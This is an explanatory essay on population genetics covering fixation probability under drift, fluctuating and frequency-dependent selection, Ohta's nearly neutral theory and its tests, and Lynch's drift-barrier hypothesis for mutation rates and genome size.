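Nearly all of a beneficial mutant's risk of being lost to drift comes while it is rare. Meyer and Shnerb (2018), in *Noise-induced stabilization and fixation in fluctuating environment*, describe a boundary at about 1/s copies, below which drift dominates and above which fixation is almost assured. For s = 0.01, the boundary is about 100 copies. A neutral mutant reaches 100 copies with probability 1/100, and a slight advantage raises this only modestly. Once a mutant with s = 0.01 has reached 100 copies, Kimura's formula gives it an 86 per cent chance of fixation, whether the population is ten thousand or ten million, as long as Ne =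 N. Selection can therefore be very effective at spreading an established variant even though drift eliminates nearly every new one.

### Very small populations

Kimura treated frequency as a continuous quantity that changes by small amounts. That is a poor description of five individuals, where one birth changes the frequency by a fifth. The Moran model, in which one individual at a time reproduces and another dies, has an exact solution for any N. If the mutant's relative fitness is r = 1 + s, a single mutant reaches fixation with probability

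(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

or 1/N when r = 1. To derive it, suppose there are i mutants. The number rises when a mutant reproduces and a non-mutant dies, and it falls when the reverse happens. The first event is always r times as likely as the second, whatever i is. It follows that each extra copy adds 1/r times as much to the chance of fixation as the copy before it did. The N contributions must sum to 1, so the first is 1/(1 + 1/r + 1/r² + … + 1/r^(N−1)), which simplifies to the formula.

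In a population of five, a neutral mutant has a 20 per cent chance of taking over. A mutant with twice the normal fitness has a 52 per cent chance, and one with half the normal fitness has a 3 per cent chance. Selection therefore affects the outcome of a twofold difference even in a population this small, but a 1 per cent advantage raises the chance only to 20.4 per cent.

Comparing Kimura's approximation with these figures requires halving its exponents, because drift is twice as fast in the Moran model. It then gives 64 per cent for the doubled fitness, which is too high, but agrees with the exact 20.4 per cent for the slight advantage. McCandlish and colleagues show that this version becomes exact if s is defined as the natural logarithm of r instead of r − 1. The two definitions are almost the same for small s, so the approximation fails when selection is strong. This error matters when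 the population is a handful of firms or states, because only strong selection makes much difference in a very small population.

### When the advantage fluctuates

The formulas so far assume a constant s, but an allele that helps in a wet year may harm in a dry one. Without drift, the outcome depends on the geometric mean of relative fitness over time. Relative fitnesses of 6/5 in one generation and 5/6 in the next cancel.

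Drift makes this calculation unreliable, because selection has little effect on an allele that is very rare or nearly fixed. Song and Zhang (2023), in *Effective fitness under fluctuating selection with genetic drift*, simulated a population of 1,000 in which a mutant had a 1 per cent advantage until it reached a frequency of 99 per cent, and a 10 per cent disadvantage above that. In one run the mutant took over although its geometric mean fitness was below 1, because the disadvantage began only when almost no other cells were left to benefit from it.

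*Fixation probability of a beneficial mutation conferring decreased generation time* derives an effective advantage for weak selection in a changing environment as a weighted average of s over the generations, with the greatest weight on the earliest ones. A mutant that arises at the beginning of a favourable season has time to become numerous enough that chance loss is unlikely.

Fluctuations in s also add their own randomness. In ordinary drift, chance affects each carrier separately, so its effects largely average out when there are many carriers. A bad season affects all carriers at once, so a larger population gives no protection. Kimura modelled a population large enough for ordinary drift to be negligible, with s varying randomly between generations. If the mean of s was a tenth of its variance, an allele at a frequency of 1 per cent had only about a 3 per cent chance of taking over.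 With the same mean advantage and no fluctuation, it would be almost certain to take over.

Ohta (1972) concluded in *Fixation probability of a mutant influenced by random fluctuation of selection intensity* that both Ne·s and the ratio of the mean of s to its variance matter. When the ratio is small, even a mutant that is harmful on average fixes much as a neutral one does. Narain and Pollak, in *On the fixation probability of a gene under random fluctuations in selection*, contrast this with Jensen's 1973 finding that variability makes a rare gene more likely to fix.

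Such results depend on how a model defines fluctuations that cancel out. Suppose an allele at 1 per cent frequency has a relative fitness of either 2 or 0.5, with equal probability. The geometric mean is 1, but the frequency goes to about 2 per cent or 0.5 per cent, an average of 1.24 per cent. If fitness is instead 1.5 or 0.5, the arithmetic mean is 1 and the expected frequency hardly changes. Rare alleles therefore have a better chance in the first kind of model than in the second, although both describe selection with no average direction.

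Meyer and Shnerb calculated how large a population must be before a small average advantage decides the outcome. They let s switch at random between two values, s₀ + γ and s₀ − γ, staying at each for δ generations on average. In their version with pairwise contests, where the winner replaces the loser, the required size is about

e^(g/2|s₀|) / g, where g = δγ²/2

If a mutant has an average advantage of 0.001 that swings by 0.2 either way, with each swing lasting one generation on average, the population must be about 1.1 million for selection to outweigh chance. With a constant advantage of 0.001, it would need to be only about 1,000. Below the required size, the mutant's fate depends mostly on the sequence of good and bad periods, and its chance of fixation is much higher than 1/N. In a population of a million with the same swings and no average advantage, that chance is about 1 in 1,000.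 Meyer and Shnerb cite field studies in which such fluctuations affect populations much more than ordinary drift does, so the simple 1/Ne threshold may often be too low.

The type of competition also matters. In a second version of the model, trees die at random and seeds compete for the gaps. A rare species fills many gaps left by the common one in a good season and declines only slightly in a bad one, because its adult trees survive. If the average advantage is small enough compared with its swings between seasons, this keeps both species at intermediate frequencies for a long time.

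In *Fate of a mutation in a fluctuating environment*, Cvijovic, Good and colleagues (2015) found that, over a wide range of conditions, selection failed to separate mutations that were substantially beneficial on average from those that were substantially harmful. Mutations that helped in one environment and harmed in another could be more likely to fix than ones that were always beneficial, even if their average effect was strongly negative. This happened even when the environment changed many times before a mutation fixed or was lost.

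### When the advantage depends on frequency

Some variants become more useful as they spread. A mutation that improves communication helps little if nobody else has it, and *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* notes that such mutations are less likely to fix and take longer to do so. Other variants do best when rare, such as one that lets its carriers eat a food that others don't.

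Kimura's method covers both cases if s is replaced by a function s(p). The slope of u at frequency p is then proportional to e^(−2Ne·A), where A is the area under the curve of s between 0 and p. Suppose that, in a population with Ne = N = 1,000, s rises steadily from −0.01 when the mutant is rare to +0.01 when it is nearly fixed. Although s averages zero over all frequencies, a new mutant is only about a sixtieth as likely to fix as a neutral one, because it must first spread against selection. If the pattern is reversed, the mutant is about nine times as likely to fix as a neutral one, but fixation may take a very long time because selection now pushes the population back towards an even mixture.

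A changing environment can combine the two patterns. Ashcroft, Altrock and Galla (2014), in *Fixation in finite populations evolving in fluctuating environments*, modelled a population that switched between an environment favouring the rarer type and one favouring whichever type was above a certain frequency. A single mutant could be more likely to take over than in either environment alone. The first environment helped the mutant type spread while it was rare, which made early loss less likely, and then held it near a balance point. If chance had carried it above that point when the environment switched, the second environment drove it to fixation.

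A mutant can also change population size as it spreads, for example by releasing an enzyme that makes more food available to everyone. Joshi and colleagues found that the chance of fixation depends mainly on how population size responds while the mutant is still rare. Suppose a mutant with s = 0.0001 appears among 1,000 individuals, and the population grows in proportion to the mutant's frequency, reaching 100,000 at fixation. The mutant would be effectively neutral in a constant population of 1,000, with a fixation chance of about 0.001. Their formula gives about 0.0035 for the growing population, because growth weakens the drift that could eliminate the mutant.

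## What does the nearly neutral theory claim, and how well does it hold?

According to the nearly neutral theory, many mutations have fitness effects so close to 1/Ne that their fate depends on chance in small populations and on selection in large ones. The geneticist Tomoko Ohta developed it in the early 1970s by modifying Motoo Kimura's neutral theory, which holds that most mutations that reach fixation have no appreciable effect on fitness.

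### Kimura's neutral theory

A protein is a chain of amino acids, each specified by three letters of DNA. In the 1960s, biochemists began counting the differences between versions of the same protein in different species. Kimura (1968), in *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level*, averaged the results for three proteins and found that a chain of 100 amino acids had changed about once in 28 million years. Specifying such a chain takes 300 of the 4 billion letters in a mammal's genome. If the whole genome changed at that rate, a new letter would replace an old one throughout the species about every two years. Geneticists call this replacement a substitution.

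That was far too fast for selection, according to a calculation Haldane published in 1957. When selection replaces one allele with another, carriers of the old allele must die or fail to reproduce. Haldane estimated that these losses add up to about 30 times the population size over the course of a substitution, and assumed that a species could lose about a tenth of its number this way per generation. That allows one substitution every 300 generations. Kimura concluded that most substitutions must involve almost no such losses, because the new alleles are nearly neutral and spread by drift.

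The argument had a serious flaw. Only about 30 million letters of a large genome code for protein, as Kern and Hahn (2018) point out in *The Neutral Theory in Light of Natural Selection*. With that figure, Kimura's method gives one substitution about every 230 years. Kern and Hahn think this correction alone removes the conflict, but they give Haldane's limit as 300 years when it was 300 generations, or 1,200 years at the four-year generation implied by Kimura's figures. That leaves a roughly fivefold gap, down from several hundredfold. Haldane's limit was also doubtful, because the American geneticist Joseph Felsenstein showed in 1971 that the maximum rate of adaptive substitution can vary by orders of magnitude with the circumstances.

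By then Kimura and Ohta had a different main argument, the steady rate at which each protein seemed to evolve. Neutral theory has a simple explanation for this. In a haploid population of N, if each gene copy produces neutral mutations at a rate μ per generation, Nμ new ones appear each generation. Each has a chance of 1/N of reaching fixation, so the substitution rate k is:

k = Nμ × 1/N = μ

A population of a million produces a thousand times as many neutral mutations as a population of a thousand, but each is a thousand times less likely to spread to the whole population. The neutral substitution rate therefore equals the neutral mutation rate at any population size, and in the long run this holds even if the size changes. Kimura later wrote that this result was only implicit in his 1968 paper.

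The neutral theory explained why proteins evolve at very different speeds by dividing mutations into neutral ones and ones so harmful that they never fix. If a fraction f of mutations is neutral, the substitution rate is k = fμ, where μ is the mutation rate. This fraction is close to zero for histones, the proteins that package DNA, because almost any change to them does damage, and close to one for fibrinopeptides, fragments that are cut off and discarded when blood clots.

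### Years or generations?

If mutation rates per generation are similar across species, neutral substitutions should accumulate at a similar rate per generation, and therefore much faster per year in mice than in elephants. Gillespie (1995), in *On Ohta's Hypothesis*, recalls that by 1971 this seemed true of DNA as a whole but not of proteins. In the protein cytochrome c, biologists had counted 29 substitutions on the line leading to humans and 20 on the line leading to fruit flies, although the generation times differ about a hundredfold. Kimura and Ohta at first assumed that neutral mutations arise at a constant rate per year, an assumption Gillespie calls untenable.

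Ohta's alternative, which she set out between 1971 and 1973, was that most amino-acid substitutions are slightly harmful. Suppose the harmful effects of mutations follow an exponential distribution, in which small effects are the most common, with an average effect s̄ well above 1/Ne. The fraction of mutations with effects below 1/Ne is then about 1/(Ne·s̄). If a generation lasts g years, the substitution rate per year is roughly:

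k ≈ μ / (Ne·s̄·g)

Small animals tend to have short generations and large populations. If generation time (g) is inversely proportional to effective population size (Ne), the product Ne·g is the same for every species, and proteins evolve at a constant rate per year.

A small animal might have one-year generations and an Ne of a million, while a large one has ten-year generations and an Ne of 100,000. Each gene copy then gains ten times as many mutations per year in the small animal. But if s̄ is 0.001, only one in a thousand of the small animal's amino-acid mutations is effectively neutral, compared with one in a hundred in the large animal, so their proteins evolve equally fast. Mutations in DNA that has no function are neutral in both species, so this DNA evolves ten times as fast in the small animal.

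The same idea helps explain levels of protein diversity. Kimura had calculated, with the diploid formula, that an Ne of only 2,300 would explain the 12 per cent heterozygosity then known from fruit-fly proteins. With an Ne of a million, close to modern estimates, the same formula and mutation rate give 98 per cent. Protein diversity need not rise in this way if the fraction of mutations that are effectively neutral shrinks as Ne grows.

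Ohta's solution depends on the effects of generation time and population size cancelling, but the two are only loosely linked. Lewin and Eyre‐Walker found that generation time predicted Ne better than any other single trait they examined, and accounted for 47 per cent of its variation after they allowed for shared ancestry. The cancellation also depends on how the fitness effects of mutations are distributed. In 1979 Kimura proposed a distribution with more mutations whose effects are very close to zero, for which the effectively neutral fraction falls only as the inverse square root of Ne. In the example above, the small animal's proteins would then evolve about three times as fast per year as the large one's.

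### Ohta's later version

A deeper problem with the early models was that they treated every new mutation as harmful relative to the currently fixed allele. After a slightly harmful mutation became fixed, even a mutation that restored the original allele would count as harmful, so proteins could only get worse.

Between 1990 and 1992, Ohta and Hidenori Tachida moved to a model in which each new allele's fitness is drawn at random from a fixed bell curve, regardless of its parent's fitness. Improvements are now possible, but they become rarer as the protein gets better. The theory therefore covers slightly beneficial mutations as well as slightly harmful ones, and the balance between drift and weak selection governs both. Proteins still evolve more slowly in large populations, because selection keeps them at a higher fitness, where few new alleles are good enough to fix.

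Gillespie simulated the model and found that it worked only within a narrow range of 2Nσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the bell curve. When 2Nσ was below about 1, evolution was practically neutral. When it was above 4, evolution practically stopped, because almost no new allele could match the one already fixed. He argued that if primates were in the practically neutral range, rodent proteins should hardly evolve at all because rodents have larger populations, but rodent proteins do evolve.

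Even inside the range, harmful mutations did not make up most substitutions. At 2Nσ = 2.5, 99.3 per cent of new mutations were harmful, but only 65 per cent of those with a realistic chance of fixation were, and exactly half of those that fixed were beneficial. Fitness stays level in the long run, so beneficial substitutions must offset harmful ones. Ohta's original claim that most amino-acid substitutions are harmful does not hold once the model is changed in this way.

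The narrow range is a weaker objection to the broader theory, because the simulation used a single bell curve, whereas changes at some positions in a protein matter much more than changes at others. If σ varies widely from position to position, a species of any size will have some positions in the range between neutrality and standstill, and the overall rate will decline gradually as Ne rises. The theory then depends on a wide spread of small fitness effects.

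### How many mutations are near the threshold?

Effective population sizes range from about 10⁴ to 10⁹ across species, so the threshold 1/Ne ranges from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁹. In all these species, selection removes a mutation that lowers fitness by 1 per cent, and a mutation that lowers it by 10⁻¹¹ is effectively neutral. Only mutations with effects between about 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁴ can have different fates in different species. The theory therefore depends on many mutations having effects in that range.

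The distribution of fitness effects describes what proportion of mutations have effects of each size. Geneticists usually infer it from allele frequencies, since selection keeps harmful alleles rarer than neutral ones. *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* (2022) reports that in such studies of multicellular species, 10 to 50 per cent of mutations commonly have estimated fitness effects below 10⁻⁵. Many of these studies covered only mutations that change an amino acid. The share across the whole genome is probably higher, because multicellular species have much DNA with no apparent function.

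Some fitness effects can be calculated from a cell's energy budget. A mutation that inserts a few extra nucleotides makes the cell use slightly more energy to copy its DNA, which by itself lowers fitness by far less than 10⁻⁵. The same insertion uses a larger fraction of a small cell's budget than of a large cell's, so s for this kind of mutation tends to be larger in bacteria than in organisms with larger cells. Bacteria also tend to have a larger Ne, and both differences make selection more effective.

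Nobody yet knows how many of the mutations with effects below 10⁻⁵ have effects near 10⁻⁶, near 10⁻⁷ or smaller still. Detecting a fitness difference of 10⁻⁵ by counting offspring for one generation would require more than ten billion offspring. Allele frequencies can't distinguish these mutations either, because they depend on the product Ne·s. In a species with an Ne of 20,000, like ours, a mutation with an effect of 10⁻⁶ behaves almost exactly like one with an effect of 10⁻⁸. According to the chapter, a large pool of such mutations exists beyond doubt, but the uncertainty about their distribution is a significant concern. The estimates also apply to random mutations, not to mutations affecting any particular trait.

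### Testing the theory with dN/dS and πN/πS

Two ratios let biologists test, without measuring s, whether selection is weaker in small populations. Both compare nonsynonymous mutations, which change an amino acid, with synonymous ones, which leave the protein unchanged.

- dN/dS compares two species. dN is the number of nonsynonymous differences divided by the number of sites where such a change could occur, and dS is the same for synonymous differences.
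- πN/πS makes the same comparison between individuals of one species, using the average diversity at each kind of site.

Suppose a gene has 750 nonsynonymous and 250 synonymous sites, and two species differ at 15 nonsynonymous and 25 synonymous sites. Then dN is 15/750, or 0.02, dS is 25/250, or 0.1, and dN/dS is 0.2. If synonymous changes are neutral and no amino-acid change was beneficial, about a fifth of amino-acid mutations were effectively neutral. The nearly neutral theory predicts that both dN/dS and this fraction will be higher in species with a smaller Ne.

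Beneficial substitutions also raise dN/dS, so a high value can reflect either weak selection against harmful mutations or strong selection for beneficial ones. Beneficial mutations affect πN/πS less, because they spend little time at intermediate frequencies.

The first comparisons, among mammals, supported Ohta's theory. Her *Interaction of Selection and Drift in Molecular Evolution* examined 17 genes in rodents, primates and hoofed mammals and found that generation time had a more conspicuous effect on synonymous substitutions than on nonsynonymous ones, as the theory predicts. *Comparative analysis of protein coding sequences* reports that synonymous substitutions accumulated almost three times as fast in rodents as in other mammals, while average dN/dS was lowest in the mouse and highest in humans. This agrees with the expected order of population sizes, but a comparison of three species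 can't separate the effect of population size from the effects of other differences between them.

The pattern is harder to see in birds. *GC-biased gene conversion conceals the prediction of the nearly neutral theory* attributes this to DNA repair, which tends to favour the letters G and C over A and T when chromosomes exchange DNA. Alleles with G or C can then spread as if selection favoured them, which distorts both dN and dS.

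Lewin and Eyre‐Walker ran a much broader test in 2026, using their estimates of Ne for eukaryotes. Across all the species with suitable data, they found no significant relation between Ne and πN/πS (p = 0.22). When they accounted for whether a species reproduces mainly sexually or asexually, πN/πS fell significantly as Ne rose (p = 0.003). At the same Ne, asexual species had higher ratios than sexual ones. Many of the asexual species are fungi and protists with large populations, so pooling them with sexual species obscures the trend.

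Selective sweeps are a plausible reason for the difference. In an asexual species, a sweep removes diversity from the whole genome at once. Harmful variation then recovers sooner than neutral variation, so πN/πS stays high for some time. Asexual species may also face weaker selection for other reasons. Some researchers attribute the high ratio in a mostly clonal duckweed partly to its simplified body and life cycle, which may have made some genes less important.

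Still, the relation is weak. Ne and reproductive mode together explain 26 per cent of the variation in πN/πS, and reproductive mode accounts for part of that. Some of the trend could be an artefact, because Ne and πN/πS are often both calculated from synonymous diversity. If that diversity is overestimated by chance, Ne comes out too high and πN/πS too low. This effect is probably small, since independent estimates of diversity for the same species agreed well. Lewin and Eyre‐Walker suggest that recent population crashes and differences between species in the distribution of fitness effects have weakened the relation. The evidence supports the direction of the theory's prediction, but Ne is a poor guide to how effective selection is in any one species.

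### Kern and Hahn against Jensen and colleagues

Kern and Hahn argued in 2018 that genome data had overwhelmingly refuted the neutral theory. They used the term to mean that differences between species are due to neutral substitutions and that a balance between mutation and drift sets the diversity within species.

Their evidence on the first claim comes from a test that John McDonald and Martin Kreitman devised in 1991, which compares differences between species with variation within one. Suppose a species has 20 nonsynonymous and 50 synonymous variants, and differs from a related species by 100 synonymous substitutions. If all these changes were neutral, there should be about 40 nonsynonymous substitutions. If there are 80, researchers attribute the extra 40, half the total, to positive selection (selection for beneficial mutations). Estimates for fruit flies have repeatedly been about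 half. In humans the overall estimate is close to zero, although many proteins that interact with pathogens show signs of positive selection.

The test can mislead when population size has changed. If a species' population was once small and is now large, slightly harmful mutations became fixed by drift in the past, but selection now keeps similar mutations rare. The resulting excess of amino-acid substitutions looks like adaptation. Hughes argues in *Near Neutrality* that many and probably most claimed cases of positive selection are of this kind. Slightly harmful variants still present in the population can cause the opposite error, because they raise the expected number of substitutions and hide real adaptation.

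Jensen, Payseur and colleagues (2019), in *The importance of the Neutral Theory in 1968 and 50 years on*, replied that the fruit-fly estimates are uncertain and concern only protein-coding sequence, which makes up less than 2 per cent of the human genome. The argument from the human genome applies less well to flies. Lewin and Eyre‐Walker cite estimates that selection acts on about 8 per cent of the human genome but perhaps as much as 70 per cent of the fruit fly's. Kern and Hahn accept that large parts of many genomes have no function, so the two sides disagree less about those parts than about what a theory of molecular evolution should explain.

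On the second claim, Kern and Hahn point out that diversity is lower where recombination is rare in almost every species examined. They infer that nearly every gene has recently been near a site under selection, so diversity is not at the balance between mutation and drift that Kimura assumed. Jensen and colleagues answer that linked selection doesn't change the rate of neutral substitution. A neutral mutation is equally likely to arise on any copy of the gene, whether or not that copy is beside a harmful allele, so its average chance of fixation is still 1/N. Widespread linked selection does lower Ne, at least as a first approximation, which makes more mutations effectively neutral and, on this view, makes drift more important.

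This reply works better for the nearly neutral theory than for Kimura's original one. According to *Pervasive Natural Selection in the Drosophila Genome?*, the neutral theory's main claims include that adaptive substitutions are negligible and that linked selection can be ignored. The first claim is probably wrong for fruit-fly proteins, and the second is wrong for many species. Jensen and colleagues defend a version in which most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, linked selection is normal and beneficial substitutions are comparatively rare. That would be a different theory under Kern and Hahn's narrower definition, but Jensen and colleagues regard it as a natural extension of the old one.

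The nearly neutral theory is compatible with a good deal of adaptation, because it concerns how the outcome changes with Ne. It roughly predicts the high share of adaptive substitutions in fruit flies and the low share in humans, since a larger population fixes more of its weakly beneficial mutations and fewer of its weakly harmful ones. The theory would be weakened if the effectiveness of selection were unrelated to Ne after controlling for confounding factors, but the eukaryote data suggest that the two are related.

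Later work has not settled the argument. Kern and Hahn call the constant rate of protein evolution an illusion, but *Half a Century of Controversy*, a more recent review, describes the roughly constant rate as still an important part of the field's thinking. The 2026 study of 178 primate species supports Kern and Hahn's view that linked selection is widespread, but suggests that its effect on the threshold is modest in primates. The study found a 40 per cent loss of diversity in the regions with the least recombination, which would raise 1/Ne in those regions by only about two-thirds.

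## What is the drift-barrier hypothesis?

The drift-barrier hypothesis states that selection improves a trait only until the next improvement would raise fitness by less than about 1/Ne, which makes it effectively neutral. Larger populations should therefore evolve more refined traits, even if selection favours the same thing in every species. The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch developed the hypothesis, which *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* describes as rooted in Ohta's nearly neutral theory. Lynch extends that theory from single mutations to how good a trait can become.

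Lynch's main example is the mutation rate. In 1937 the American geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked why selection had not reduced it to zero, since most mutations that affect fitness are harmful. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* quotes Sturtevant's conclusion that "no answer seems possible at present". Lynch answers that in a finite population, selection eventually becomes too weak to lower the rate further.

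### How selection acts against mutators

A mutator is a variant that raises the mutation rate, for example by damaging a gene for DNA repair. Suppose it has no other effect. It then lowers its carriers' fitness only through the harmful mutations it causes elsewhere in the genome, and only while those mutations remain in the same genome as the mutator. Following an argument that Kimura made in 1967, Lynch multiplies three factors:

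disadvantage of the mutator = ΔU × s × t

- ΔU is the number of extra harmful mutations the mutator causes per genome per generation.
- s is the fraction by which each of them lowers fitness.
- t is the average number of generations for which a mutation stays with the mutator that caused it.

ΔU × t is the average number of extra mutations that accompany a copy of the mutator at any time, and multiplying this number by s gives the total reduction in fitness they cause.

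In an asexual population, a mutation and its mutator stay together until selection eliminates them. Carriers of the mutation leave a fraction s fewer descendants each generation, so the mutation lasts about 1/s generations. The mutator's disadvantage is therefore ΔU × s × 1/s, which equals ΔU. If ΔU is 0.001 and each mutation reduces fitness by 10 per cent, the mutator is accompanied by an average of 0.01 extra mutations. If each reduces fitness by 1 per cent, the average is 0.1. The total disadvantage is 0.001 in both cases, because milder mutations last longer.

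Sex separates the mutator from most of the harmful mutations it causes. A harmful mutation on a different chromosome has a one in two chance of passing to the same offspring as the mutator, so the two stay together for about two generations. The disadvantage falls to about 2s·ΔU, or 0.00002 in the example with 1 per cent mutations, a fiftieth of its value without sex. The mutations do as much harm as before, but mostly to individuals that don't carry the mutator. Some mutations arise close to the mutator on its own chromosome and stay with it longer, but *The Population-Genetic Environment* estimates that this at most doubles the disadvantage.

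If recombination separates the pair with probability r per generation, it stays together for one more generation with probability (1 − r)(1 − s). This gives t = 1/(r + s − rs), which is 1/s without recombination (r = 0) and close to 2 with free recombination (r = 0.5) when s is small.

Lafond, Saravanakumar and colleagues, in *Reproductive mode and the evolution of mutation rate*, tested these results by simulating the spread of an antimutator, a variant that lowers the mutation rate, among 2,000 diploid individuals. With s = 0.07, the antimutator was 6.4 times as likely to reach fixation in an asexual population as in a sexual one. They give the predicted ratio as 6.6, but their formula gives 7.6, so the agreement is a little looser than they report. When individuals reproduced sexually once every hundred generations, the antimutator's chance of fixation was not detectably different from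 that in a fully asexual population.

### Where the barrier lies

Let U be the number of new harmful mutations per genome per generation. In an asexual population, an antimutator that cuts U by a fraction η has an advantage of ηU. Each time such a variant spreads through the whole population, U falls, so the next cut of the same proportion gives a smaller advantage. Once ηU is below 1/Ne, the next antimutator is effectively neutral.

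Suppose an asexual population has Ne = 100,000 and U = 0.02, the median of the estimates Lafond and colleagues cite from 24 studies, and each antimutator cuts U by a tenth. The first antimutator has an advantage of 0.002, which is two hundred times 1/Ne, so selection strongly favours it. After about 50 steps, U is 0.0001 and the next step gives an advantage of only 0.00001, which equals 1/Ne, so the population has reached the barrier. If Ne were ten million, selection could favour about 44 more steps and reduce U to 0.000001. With free recombination and s = 0.07, the value of U at the barrier is about seven times higher for both population sizes.

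The barrier's position depends on how much each available antimutator lowers the mutation rate. At U = 0.0001, an antimutator that halved the rate would still have an advantage of five times 1/Ne. But an antimutator's advantage is limited by the number of harmful mutations it can prevent, so once U is below 1/Ne, even one that made copying perfect would be effectively neutral.

U is the mutation rate per DNA site multiplied by the number of sites where a mutation does harm. *Drift-barrier hypothesis and mutation-rate evolution* therefore predicts that the rate per site falls as either the amount of coding DNA or Ne increases. If two species have the same Ne but one has ten times as many sites where a mutation does harm, that species should evolve a tenth of the other's rate per site.

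The same reasoning applies to the individual enzymes that copy DNA. Cells use one or two accurate enzymes for almost all copying and less accurate ones to patch short damaged stretches. If a patching enzyme copies a thousandth as many letters as a main copying enzyme, halving its error rate prevents a thousandth as many mutations, so it reaches the barrier at an error rate a thousand times higher. Lynch argues that these enzymes are inaccurate because selection for accuracy is too weak to improve them, while some biologists think they evolved to be inaccurate because they supply useful variation under stress. Lynch and Ackerman also use the hypothesis to argue that selection does not set a separate mutation rate for each gene, since protecting one gene among thousands would prevent very few mutations.

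*What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* (de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension of the hypothesis that accounts for lifespan, in which a mutator adds mutations every year instead of every generation. The mutator then does more damage per generation in long-lived animals, which partly offsets the stronger drift in their smaller populations.

### A balance of selection, drift and mutation bias

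Drift alone would not hold the mutation rate at the barrier, because it is equally likely to raise or lower the rate. The hypothesis also depends on mutation bias, a tendency for mutators to arise more often than antimutators. This bias is plausible because many more mutations break a repair gene than improve it. Selection lowers the rate when it is above the barrier. Below the barrier, mutators and antimutators are both effectively neutral, so the more numerous mutators gradually raise the rate.

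The balance can be calculated from the ratio of fixation probabilities. An antimutator with advantage s is e^(2Ne·s) times as likely to reach fixation as a mutator with the same disadvantage. If B mutators arise for every antimutator, the two kinds replace each other equally often when e^(2Ne·s) = B, or

s = ln(B)/(2Ne)

This is 1.15/Ne for B = 10 and 2.3/Ne for B = 100, so even a large error in the bias hardly moves the barrier. But if B = 1, there is no balance, and the rate would keep falling, though more and more slowly. Lafond and colleagues point out that there is little direct evidence for the bias, and that researchers have isolated many antimutators. The upward pressure could instead arise because greater accuracy directly reduces fitness.

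They also question the derivation's simplifying assumption that variants affecting the mutation rate arise and spread one at a time. In an asexual population, several antimutators may compete, and only one can succeed. Mutators may also accumulate by drift. Asexual species therefore need not evolve lower mutation rates than sexual ones, even though selection on each variant is stronger in asexual species.

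### Why the commonest state need not be the best

*Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* applies the same balance to a single site with a good allele and a bad one. The good allele has an advantage s. Mutation turns bad into good at a rate v and good into bad at a rate u. If mutations are rare enough, the population nearly always has one allele fixed, and in the long run it must switch from bad to good as often as from good to bad. The fractions of time it spends in each state therefore satisfy

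time good / time bad = (v/u) × e^(2Ne·s)

Suppose s is one in a million and mutations to the bad allele are ten times as frequent as mutations back. A population with Ne = 100,000 has the good allele 11 per cent of the time. This rises to 42 per cent with Ne = 1,000,000 and 98 per cent with Ne = 3,000,000. Selection always favours the good allele, but the bad one is more common until Ne reaches about 1.15 million. Among many separate species with the same Ne, the same percentages give the share that have the good allele at any one moment. A biologist who assumed that the more common allele was the better adapted one would therefore be wrong about populations below that size.

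If a trait depends on many sites, a population will rarely have the good allele at all of them, even without mutation bias. With 100 independent sites, equal mutation rates in both directions and 2Ne·s = 2 at each site, any one site has its good allele 88 per cent of the time, but all 100 have it at once only about three millionths of the time. Only one combination has the good allele at every site, while 100 combinations have one bad allele and 4,950 have two.

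Linkage between the sites makes selection even less effective. In a population of more than 500,000, nearly all sites with s = 0.00001 should have the good allele if they recombine freely. In simulations reported in the chapter, the great majority of these sites had the bad allele when they were completely linked.

### Traits with an optimum

Many traits, such as body temperature, work best at an intermediate value. Lynch and Menor (2025), in *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection*, simulated asexual populations in which fitness followed a bell curve around the optimal trait value. Each of 10 to 10,000 linked sites added either one unit or nothing to the trait.

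When the optimum was in the middle of the possible range and mutation was unbiased, populations of every size averaged at the optimum over the long term, though smaller ones drifted further to either side. Large and small populations have different averages only if mutation pulls the trait away from the optimum, which happens if mutation is biased or the optimum is close to the limit of what the sites can produce.

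If the optimum requires the good allele at every site, the population falls short because selection weakens near the top of the bell curve. There, being d units short reduces fitness by about s·d², so gaining one more unit raises it by about 2s·d. This gain falls below 1/Ne when d is about 1/(2Ne·s), which matches Lynch and Menor's formula for many sites and no mutation bias. For s = 0.000001, the average is about 50 units short with Ne = 10,000 and about 5 short with Ne = 100,000.

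Linkage can make Ne in this formula far smaller than the actual population size, N. In simulations with many sites and biased mutation, it sometimes fell to around a thousandth of N, while Ne estimated from neutral diversity was rarely below a quarter of N. The usual estimates of Ne, which are based on diversity, may therefore greatly overstate how well selection can refine a trait.

### Enzymes, genome size and cellular errors

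Lynch (2018), in *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features*, argues that such models suit traits inside cells, where conditions stay similar for long periods. An enzyme's speed often depends on a small or moderate number of amino acids, each of which either increases or reduces it. The stability of a folded protein can be modeled the same way.

Improvements to such traits often bring diminishing returns, because a faster enzyme helps less once other steps limit growth. Suppose the first improvement raises fitness by 1 per cent and each later one adds half as much as the one before. Selection can favour about 10 improvements when Ne is 100,000 and about 23 when it is a billion. A population ten thousand times larger gains only about 13 more improvements, so a drift barrier doesn't always produce large differences in performance.

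Genome size depends on how much energy extra DNA requires. According to *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process*, a cell uses about 100 molecules of ATP, its main energy carrier, for each pair of DNA letters, while building a bacterium with a volume of one cubic micrometre takes about 27 billion. An insertion of a thousand useless letter pairs therefore lowers the bacterium's fitness by about 4 × 10⁻⁶, enough for selection to remove it if Ne is 10⁸. In a cell with a hundred times the volume, the same insertion lowers fitness by about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and is effectively neutral unless Ne exceeds about 20 million. Useless DNA can therefore build up in species with large cells and small populations.

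*Half a Century of Controversy* extends the hypothesis to how accurately cells copy genes into RNA and then splice the RNA, cutting out the parts they don't need. Such errors are one source of cellular noise, the random differences between cells with identical genes. Selection against these errors may be weak because most of their effects disappear within a generation.

### Rival explanations

Sturtevant speculated that organisms might be physically unable to prevent all mutations. Chemistry must set some minimum error rate, but Lynch doubts that organisms are close to it. Antimutators appear readily in laboratory populations, so error rates can still fall. Lynch argues similarly about growth rates. Lynch, Trickovic and Kempes (2022), in *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size*, found that maximum growth rate falls with size among organisms with nucleated cells, but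 less steeply than any proposed physical model predicts. They suggest that larger species accumulate mutations that each slow growth slightly.

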